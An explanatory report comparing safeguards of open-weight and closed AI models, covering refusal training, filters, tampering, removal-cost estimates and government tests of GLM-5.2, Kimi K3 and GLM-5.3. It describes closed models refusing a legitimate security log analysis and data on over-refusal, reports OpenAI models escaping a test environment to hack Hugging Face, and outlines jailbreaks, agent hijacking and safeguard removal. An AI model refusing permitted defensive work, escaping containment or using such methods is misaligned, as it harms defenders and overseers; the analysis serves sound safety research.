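# Will the safeguards of open-weight AI models converge with those of closed models?

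## Open weights, closed weights and the layers of protection

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and everyone else uses the model through an app or programming interface that the developer controls. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama models are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Developers of both kinds use safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, for instance with a cyberattack or with making a virus more harmful. Whether the safeguards of the two kinds can become equally strong depends a good deal on whether each safeguard is part of the weights or part of the service around them.

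### What weights are, and what holding them allows

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. The weights hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input.

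Developers set a model's weights in two main stages. In pretraining, they feed the model an enormous body of text, images or other material and adjust the weights until it has broad knowledge of the world. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by a large group of experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to make the model a helpful assistant or adapt it to a task such as reading radiology scans. This takes far less computing power, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples.

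A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of the expensive stage for free and only has to pay for the cheap stage, which they can use to change the model however they like.

A customer of a hosted service can do little more than send text in and get text back. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, but they run the training on their own machines and can look at the data first. By contrast, someone who holds the weights can run the model without an internet connection, inspect its internal computations, train it further, edit the weights directly or merge it with another model, all without anyone else knowing.

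This gives an attacker two broad ways around a safeguard. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was meant to refuse, with the weights left as they are. Tampering means changing the weights or the internal workings so that the safeguards no longer hold. Jailbreaks are a problem for both kinds of model. Tampering is mostly a problem for open weights, though not entirely: Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that customers can override the safeguards of some hosted models through the fine-tuning service. (Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models.)

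Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders can alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. Calling open-weight models "open source", as people often do, therefore usually overstates how open they are.

### The layers, from training data to withdrawal

Safeguards are either model-level or system-level. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too. System-level safeguards are whatever the host runs around the model, and they are not included in the download.

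The earliest layer is the choice of training data. A developer can leave out material on, for example, dangerous virology, so that the model never learns it. This layer remains in place after a user downloads the model, and Tse and colleagues count it among the most durable defences available, because a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never had. However, the user can still give the model the missing information in a document or through a web search.

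The next layer is refusal training, a form of fine-tuning. People write example answers or rate the model's own, and the training rewards the answers they prefer, including polite refusals of harmful requests. Developers also collect known jailbreaks and train the model to withstand them, but attackers keep finding new ones; one crowdsourcing effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A freshly downloaded model will also refuse harmful requests, but its refusals do not reliably survive changes the new owner may make. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that even refusal training designed to resist tampering can be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples.

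The remaining layers are all part of the system. Filters are separate programs that screen what the user types and what the model produces, and block what looks harmful. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, but the person running the model can leave it off. The UK AI Security Institute still sees value in publishing one because it prevents accidents, stops unsophisticated users and gives honest companies something to build on.

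A filter checks one exchange at a time, while monitoring looks for patterns across many. Monitoring works only if someone other than the user keeps records, and nobody else does once the user has downloaded the model.

Identity checks are limited even on closed services. Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to show a government photo ID, and perhaps take a live selfie, to use certain capabilities or as part of integrity checks. But SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the requirement in its updated privacy policy as covering a small subset of users, whose accounts it had flagged but not banned. A site that distributes open weights could also ask for identification, but it could not make people who pass on copies ask for it.

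Developers can't enforce account bans on people who download a model, because they don't need an account to run it. Open and closed models differ most in the remaining protections, patches and withdrawal. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, and hosting sites can remove the old one, which deters casual users, but existing copies still work.

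Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. The company can filter content, keep logs and ban accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can. But it cannot stop a customer it has turned away from downloading the same weights and running them at home.

### One request by two routes

ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes the kind of request these layers are meant to catch. Somebody asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The research aimed to alter how well the virus spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines but said it could also make the virus more dangerous.

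On a hosted service running a closed model, a harmful request has to get past several safeguards. The user needs an account. A filter may block the prompt before it reaches the model, the model may refuse, or a second filter may block the answer. A request that gets past all of these still leaves a record.

A closed service's records of use can matter more than its blocking of individual requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them, partly because its members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's investigators eventually worked out the purpose, banned the accounts and passed information to public and private partners.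 By then, the group had test-fired a rocket (apparently without success) and built a simulation toolkit that did not depend on Claude. The company has since added filters for weapons work. The later layers of a closed service therefore limit the damage when earlier ones fail, but do not undo it. The evidence also comes from the company itself and covers only the cases its staff found, so outsiders cannot tell how many they missed.

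Now suppose the same person runs an open-weight model on a private machine. There is no account, and no filter unless the user installs one. The prompt goes straight to the model, which will answer unless it doesn't know the answer or refuses. If it refuses, the user can keep rewording the prompt, because nobody is counting the attempts. If rewording fails, the user can remove the safeguards or download a model from which someone else has already removed them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the main site for sharing open models held more than 6,500 with tags indicating that someone had removed the safeguards. The site took down one that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up. A tagged model may not be very capable, so the figure measures availability more than danger.

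Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with people who lack that skill.

Some users use both closed and self-hosted models at once. Anthropic found a China-based actor using Claude to build targeting software for electronic warfare. The actor had connected that software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the Claude accounts but could not switch off the self-hosted model.

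### Five differences

Casper and colleagues name five features that make the risks of open-weight models harder to manage. Users can disable safety tools that sit outside the model, and they can tamper with the weights. Copies spread quickly and nobody can recall them. Nobody can monitor or moderate use centrally, and the supply chains are more complex. They add that researchers cannot easily find out where open models have gone or what people do with them.

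Once a model is downloaded, its developer loses external tools, recall and central monitoring, and better training methods will not bring any of them back. Resistance to tampering is a matter of degree, and it is where progress could narrow the difference between open and closed models. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful changes sufficiently onerous. How onerous they can become is an open research question. Tampering already causes harm, as altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

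A closed model normally comes from one developer, or from a few that coordinate closely. An open model may pass through many developers, often in several countries, who each adapt it and publish the result. Any of them can plant a harmful behaviour, and once harm occurs it is hard to say who should be held responsible. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard evaluations often missed this. A flaw in a popular base model can spread to everything built on it, and a fix helps only those who install it.

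### What openness is good for

The same features have large benefits. Users can run the model on their own machines, so sensitive data can stay there and the model works without a reliable internet connection. Users with a copy do not depend on a provider, who might raise prices, change the model or end the service. Security teams can run and adapt open models on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, without waiting on the few companies that offer closed models.

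Adaptation is probably the most widely used benefit of open weights. Developers who cannot afford to pretrain a model can fine-tune an open one for a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes, uses that a large company may not consider worth the effort. Supporters also expect open weights to spread the power to build and govern AI beyond a few firms and countries.

Some research also requires access to a model's weights. Scientists who study how a model computes its answers have to see inside it, which they cannot do through an interface that returns only text. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. The study of tampering also depends on models that outsiders can modify. When more people examine a model, somebody is more likely to find its flaws, although the *International AI Safety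 Report 2026* cautions that this is not guaranteed.

Whether these benefits outweigh the risks depends on what the model can do. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights. The report limits this view to models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and even for those it makes the judgement depend on how much risk decision-makers are willing to accept.

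## What it would mean for the safeguards to converge

The "gap" between open and closed safeguards can mean any of four quantities, and one can shrink while the others stay the same. The response gap is the difference in how often open and closed models, as released, answer dangerous requests. The prompt-robustness gap is the difference in how much effort it takes to get forbidden answers by prompting alone. The removal-cost gap is the difference in the least money and skill needed to get a dangerous capability out of a model despite its safeguards. The residual-harm gap is how much more misuse would follow from releasing a model openly than from keeping it closed.

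### Counting answers and counting effort

The response gap is the easiest to measure. A tester sends the same dangerous requests to both models and compares the share that each answers. If the open model answers 30% and the closed model 5%, the gap is 25 percentage points.

The result of comparing open and closed models depends on which protections the tester leaves on. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a study of defences for groups of AI agents, ran GPT-5 behind a filter in Microsoft's Azure cloud but ran two closed Claude models without one. The unfiltered Claude models often behaved more like a locally run Llama model than like GPT-5, and the paper concludes that its results do not support a general claim that open models are less safe. Tests without filters compare the models' refusal training, but an attacker using a hosted service also has to get past its filters.

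Prompt robustness matters because a model may refuse every plainly worded request and still answer one that has been reworded ten times. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this for hosted models. A developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, and plots the hours each member spends against the number of dangerous requests they get answered. When a member does something that would get a real user banned, the developer adds the time that user would need to get a new account. Nobody can be banned from an open model on a private machine, so its curve includes only the time spent on prompts.

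### Removal cost as the cheapest route

An attacker who wants a dangerous capability does not care which safeguard fails. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, gives the standard way to reason about this in computer security. Where an attacker can choose among several routes, the cost of the attack is that of the cheapest. Where a route needs several steps, their costs add up. Applied to AI models, this gives two formulas:

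Removal cost (open) = min(prompting, tampering, training a model from scratch)

Removal cost (closed) = min(prompting under monitoring, stealing the weights, using an equally capable open model)

For an open model, the cost of training from scratch limits how expensive it is useful to make removing a safeguard. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that nobody will pay to strip a safeguard if building the same model without it costs less.

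Stealing a closed model's weights is mainly an option for states. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that weights are a good target for protection but grants that securing anything against sophisticated attackers is very hard. The essay cites Stuxnet, a cyberattack that reportedly cost around a billion dollars, as an example of what such attackers can spend.

The last route for the closed model is to remove the open model's safeguards and use the open model instead, so its cost is the open model's removal cost. This route belongs in the formula because the attacker wants the help and has no reason to care which model provides it.

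Only the easiest route matters, so strengthening the defenses on any other route achieves nothing. Schneier gives the example of people who use an encrypted email program and worry about the length of their keys, when an attacker could much more easily record what they type. A developer who makes an open model's refusals very hard to bypass with prompts has the same problem if someone can easily remove them by further training.

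The cost of removing safeguards also depends on who removes them. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. Once a professional team has published a model with its safeguards removed, an ordinary user pays only for the download and the machine to run it on. Researchers who publish a removal cost should therefore specify whether it applies to whoever first removes the safeguards or to everyone who later uses the modified model.

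### From cost to harm

Clymer and colleagues also show how to convert the effort of evading safeguards into an estimate of harm. Their method also needs a curve relating the time a novice spends on an attack to the chance that it succeeds, and a distribution of how much time novices are willing to spend. Safeguards increase the time needed to reach any given chance of success, so more people give up before they reach it. The developer calculates the added risk by estimating the harm with the safeguarded assistant available and subtracting the harm that would occur if the assistant did not exist. The inputs rest partly on surveys of experts, so a precise-looking result may still be quite uncertain.

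For the residual-harm gap, the right comparison is between an open release and a hosted release of the same model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls this kind of difference marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add relative to a stated alternative, such as closed models or older technology. The paper examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out parts of the analysis needed to show marginal risk. It also warns against assuming that a closed release is safe, since the safeguards of hosted services fail too.

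A developer who uses the previous open model as the baseline for each new one may find only a small added risk every time. Tse and colleagues note that these increases can compound into a large one over successive releases.

### Same date or same capability, upward or downward

A tester also has to decide which closed model to compare with a given open one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal page, gives figures for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, a score the closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

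Comparing GLM-5.2 with Fable 5, a model from the same time, helps show what attackers can get today. But the result depends on the strength of the models as well as their safeguards, since an attacker gains less by defeating a weak model's safeguards. Comparing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a model of the same capability, helps show whether developers of open models protect a given ability as well as closed developers do.

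Matching open and closed models by capability is uncertain. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The lag between open and closed models also varies by field. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average capability lag at four months in the first months of 2026. In October, it put the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months. A comparison of safeguards against cyber misuse should therefore use models with similar scores on cyber tests.

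The effort needed to defeat the safeguards of open and closed models could become equal in two ways, and only the first would make misuse harder. In upward convergence, open models become as hard to strip of their safeguards as closed models are to misuse. In downward convergence, closed models' safeguards lose their effect because attackers can get the same help from an open model.

If an equally capable open model exists, the formula for the closed model's removal cost already includes it as a substitute, so that cost cannot be higher than the open model's. The gap between models of the same capability is then closed by definition, however strong the closed developer's filters are. A tester who wants to compare the safeguards themselves should report the closed model's removal cost both with and without the substitute.

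### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an open model starts well behind a closed one in both ability and refusals. Its developer first improves the refusal training and later releases a successor that matches the closed model's ability. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | At the start | After better refusal training | After the successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests the closed model answers | 5% | 5% | 5% |
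| Dangerous requests the open model answers | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| **Response gap** | **25 points** | **0** | **0** |
| Open: prompting | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Open: tampering | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Open: training from scratch | $20 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| **Removal cost, open** | **$300** | **$300** | **$300** |
| Closed: prompting under monitoring | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
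| Closed: stealing the weights | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Closed: equally capable open model | none exists | none exists | $300 |
| **Removal cost, closed** | **$20,000** | **$20,000** | **$300** |

Better refusal training eliminates the response gap, so open models now refuse as reliably as closed ones. But the prompt-robustness gap shrinks only from $19,000 to $18,000. The open model's removal cost does not change, because tampering is still the cheapest route, so an attacker with $300 would be no worse off than before.

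The $300 figure is plausible for a small model. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that undoing the most durable safeguard it discusses would cost about $200 in computing for a model with roughly seven billion parameters. Nobody has established how this cost grows for much larger models.

The open-weight successor closes the gap by making the closed model's safeguards as easy to get around as its own are to remove, since people can use the open model instead. The closed model's filters and account checks are no weaker than before and still stop people who don't look elsewhere, but they no longer matter to anyone prepared to run an open model.

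Upward convergence would require both tampering and prompting to become more expensive. If the developer raised the cost of tampering to $50,000, the successor's removal cost would rise only to $2,000, because prompting would then be the cheapest method. If prompting also became ten times as expensive, the removal cost would reach $20,000. The substitute would then cost $20,000 too, so the closed model would regain its full protection. But this works only if every open model of that ability is equally resistant, because a single weak release would bring both costs down again.

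Residual harm depends on how many people have budgets between the two removal costs. Take 100 would-be attackers, and imagine that 45 of them would pay $300 but not $20,000. Before any equally capable substitute exists, releasing a model openly lets those 45 through, where a hosted release would have stopped them. If nobody's budget fell in that range, the same difference in removal cost would make no difference to harm. (The real calculation is messier, because a hosted service can also report people to the police.)

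### The "safety gap" inside one model

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) uses "safety gap" as a technical term for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. This differs from all four quantities above. The paper introduces software for measuring the gap and applies it to two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion), with tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

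A direct test would need realistic weapons questions with correct answers, which would be dangerous to publish. Dombrowski and colleagues instead multiplied two scores, compliance and accuracy. Compliance is the share of 1,111 openly dangerous questions that a model answers instead of refusing. Accuracy is its score on a multiple-choice test of related but mostly harmless knowledge. A model gets zero overall if it always refuses, even if it knows the subject, or if its test answers are all wrong.

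They then removed the safeguards by further training or by editing the weights, and measured again. The table gives the rounded products for biology, calculated from their published scores, before and after a short round of training on harmful examples.

| Model | As released | Safeguards removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
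| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap grows with model size. The overall trend supports them, but the reasons differ between the Llama and Qwen families. Most of the Llama models refused nearly everything as released, so the gap grew because larger models could do more once their safeguards were stripped. They knew more, and they also answered more of the questions after stripping. The smallest Qwen models already answered about three quarters of the dangerous biology questions as released, so they had few safeguards to lose. Much of the growth in that family comes from larger models refusing more often as released.

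A smaller safety gap can mean worse safeguards. The gap is zero both for a model that never refuses and for one whose safeguards nobody can remove. The Llama 70B model has a smaller gap than the 8B model because it answered 18% of the dangerous questions as released.

The safety gap also doesn't measure closed models, since it compares each open model only with a version of itself stripped of safeguards. It measures what an attacker gains by removing the safeguards, but not the resources needed to remove them. If the developer of an open model improves only its refusals, the response gap narrows because the released model behaves more like a closed one, while the safety gap widens because the released model differs more from its stripped version.

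The measure is still useful as a warning. A developer who tested only the released Llama 405B would have seen a score of 0.03 and missed the 0.68 it scored with its safeguards removed. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the safety gap before training begins, when they can still change the model's size or safeguards. But the scores are a rough proxy. Each test question has four options, so a model that guessed every answer would score about 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that they tested only two model families, and no models built to resist tampering.

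### When the refusal was the problem

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading models on commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

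A test that treated the log analysis as a dangerous request would have counted the closed models' refusals as successes and GLM-5.2's help as a failure. But the refusals reduced safety in this case, because they slowed the victim of an attack without preventing any attack.

The case also shows a defender taking the substitute route. When the hosted models refused, Hugging Face only had to run an open model instead. An attacker could have done the same. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help AI agents develop software exploits, so intruders can get help from it just as the investigators did.

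In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, as seeing no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. Those tasks include exploit development, so following this rule would deliberately bring about downward convergence. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng treats the Hugging Face case as a clear example of open models making defence easier. He is right about this investigation, but we cannot learn from one investigation how often the same model helps attackers. Hugging Face itself was more cautious, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

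OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack came from its own models, which had escaped a test environment. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals reduced and its production filters off. No outsider had jailbroken a closed model or tampered with an open one, so the attack is not evidence about any of the four gaps. OpenAI later reported that the safeguards in its public service would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

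*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer networks in an official US competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, counting evasive or very general answers as refusals. These models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. None of them refused to analyse logs, which suggests that the attack code in Hugging Face's log mattered more than the type of task.

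Extra refusals do not always add protection. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a standing instruction meant to make a model more ready to refuse. The instruction blocked none of the harmful requests, but with it the model refused 39 of 100 harmless ones, compared with 8 without it.

Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, a closed developer can vary refusals according to who is asking. After the intrusion, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams wider access. Telling the model about one's credentials is no substitute. In the competition data, requests that mentioned being authorised were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for the rest, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. The host therefore has to verify credentials outside the model.

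Fewer refusals mean less safety only when the additional answers help attackers more than defenders. Anyone reporting a response gap should also report the difference in how often the models refuse legitimate requests. Otherwise a developer could close the gap by making an open model refuse almost everything.

### Questions that someone else could settle

Forecasts about convergence are easier to check if they specify a date, a threshold and a judge. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are natural judges because they already test open models and have jointly assessed one, Kimi K3. The thresholds below are judgment calls, and each question has a deadline of 31 December 2027.

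- For the response gap: will either institute report that the best open-weight model, run without added filters, answers at most five percentage points more dangerous requests than the best closed model on its ordinary service? The two models' refusal rates on legitimate requests must also lie within five points of each other.

- For the prompt-robustness gap: will a published exercise, using the same testers and the same requests on the best model of each kind, find that the open model takes at least half as long to jailbreak as the closed one? The clock stops when a tester has a method that works on nearly any dangerous question, and time lost to bans counts.

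- For removal cost: will an independent team with $30,000 and a free choice of method fail to recover the dangerous capability of any of the three most capable open-weight models? Clymer and colleagues use that sum as the upper limit of a lone novice's means. Testing three models guards against crediting one careful developer with a change in the whole field, and a yes could only come from upward convergence.

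- For the residual-harm gap: will either institute estimate, for a named model with dangerous capabilities, that open release adds less than a tenth to the harm expected from offering the same model only as a hosted service? The estimate must count defensive uses and the open substitutes already available. Nobody can observe the same model both released and withheld, so this question can settle only what the institute estimates, and forecasters should expect experts to dispute the answer.

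## How open and closed models respond to dangerous requests as released

Chinese companies made most of the leading open-weight models of 2025 and 2026, so most published tests of how open models handle dangerous requests used Chinese models. The testers include two government institutes, a non-profit, a security firm and Anthropic, which competes with the companies whose models it tested. They gave the models different requests, and some ran the closed models with filters on while others switched the filters off.

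### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) in September 2025. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, CAISI compared them with OpenAI and Anthropic models on 19 measures, and the American models did better on most. The evaluation covered ability, security and political censorship as well as safeguards.

CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a well-known jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

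This is a rough measure of prompt robustness, because it tests the models only against a prompt that somebody had already found. An attacker could get R1-0528 to comply with almost no effort by copying the prompt from the internet. The American models' 8% is harder to interpret, because an attacker who spent a week on the problem might have succeeded much more often.

CAISI's American reference models also included one with open weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the evaluation compared DeepSeek with American developers and only partly compared open models with closed ones.

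### GLM-5.2 and the importance of stated intent

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tests an open model's safeguards in more detail. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding filters, so it used the model as an attacker with a private copy would. It accessed the American models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, through online services with the same filters the public gets.

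In one test, CAISI made 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, such as planning an attack, writing malicious code, carrying out sabotage and evading common defences. Many cyber tasks are as useful to defenders as to attackers, so CAISI clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in every request. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and picked the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests.

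CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained by checking it for keywords specific to the question. A jailbreak sometimes gets a model to respond without saying anything useful, and counting only refusals would record that as a successful attack. Even the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

The result was very different in the next test, where GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI took ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model gets a version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with a known vulnerability and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The model works as an agent, with tools and up to 300 turns. CAISI recorded how far each model got before it refused or the service blocked it.

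The two results are consistent because CAISI stated a malicious purpose in the 30 cyber requests but not in the exploit tasks. A browser company's security team might set those exploit tasks to find out how serious a flaw is. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when a request is not overtly malicious. The model seems to react mainly to the purpose users state, and a real attacker has no reason to state a malicious one.

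In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. This held with and without jailbreaks. CAISI graded only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so the result is better evidence of willingness to answer than of how much the answers would help someone.

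CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly devised new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. Counting rounds comes closer to measuring an attacker's effort than testing a fixed list of jailbreaks. But CAISI did this for only one attacker goal and one kind of hidden message. Hijacking also targets the user, while the prompt-robustness gap concerns users who want to do harm.

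These tests are small. A model that refuses one exploit task in five would still refuse none of ten tasks about 11% of the time. In a test of 30 requests, each request changes a model's score by more than three percentage points, and two models that both answer about 10% of requests on average could score 15 points apart by chance. A tester would need nearly 300 requests per model to establish that the gap in response rates is under five points.

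### Kimi K3 and the British tests

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro and places them four to seven months behind the closed frontier. Refusals would have stopped the models from completing tasks, but AISI's testers found their work "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly when asked to reverse-engineer software (work out how a finished program operates), but repeating the request a few times was enough to get past this.

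In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations.

K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 at these tasks, scoring 32% on ExploitBench against GLM-5.2's 24%. In a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and GLM-5.2 completed 11. The whole attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and K3 finished it in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI take this to mean that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if somebody tells it to and gives it initial access. A well-run company would be a harder target, because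 the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

The most capable American models were still far ahead. They averaged 28.5 steps in the network attack, and in about 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks they reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing on the target, which K3 never achieved. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do. The assessment shows how K3 responded to dangerous tasks, but the response gap can't be calculated from it because it does not report how the public versions of the closed models would have responded.

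### SaferAI's finding of no refusals

The AI safety non-profit SaferAI reported on GLM-5.2 in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber work and dual-use biology (biology with both legitimate and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

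This does not necessarily contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, because SaferAI was running a benchmark of ability. Such benchmarks usually set a technical problem without saying that the user means harm, so they are much more like CAISI's ten exploit tasks than its 30 malicious requests. CAISI also found no refusals on the exploit tasks.

The biology results are harder to reconcile. GLM-5.2 must have declined some of CAISI's sensitive questions, since it answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models. SaferAI may have asked milder dual-use questions than CAISI, or counted evasive answers differently. CAISI keeps its biology questions private, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets.

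Not all of Opus 4.7's refusals improve safety, because security researchers do the same kind of work these benchmarks test. Hugging Face's staff ran into similar refusals while investigating a break-in. SaferAI found that the closed model's safeguards stop this work far more often, but its result doesn't show how well they distinguish attackers from defenders.

Z.ai did not answer TechCrunch's questions. The Next Web notes that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although Z.ai co-wrote the general framework for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues.

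### GLM-5.3 and a competitor's test

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks of extra safety work. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that, according to the company, its precautions include systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to make the model reject malicious tasks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.ai restricted sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. Of these measures, only the training is part of the weights.

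On 17 September, CAISI assessed the cyber abilities of the new model, GLM-5.3. It found them to be the strongest of any open-weight model so far, about four months behind those of the leading American systems.

Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. They conclude that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse".

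Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to Claude, and GLM-5.3 is a rival that anyone can download. Anthropic also chose the attacks and ran them against its own defences, which it knows better than anyone else. If one attack fails against Claude, a different one might still work. The comparison would be fairer if an outside tester had looked for the best attack on each model separately, as CAISI did with its public jailbreaks.

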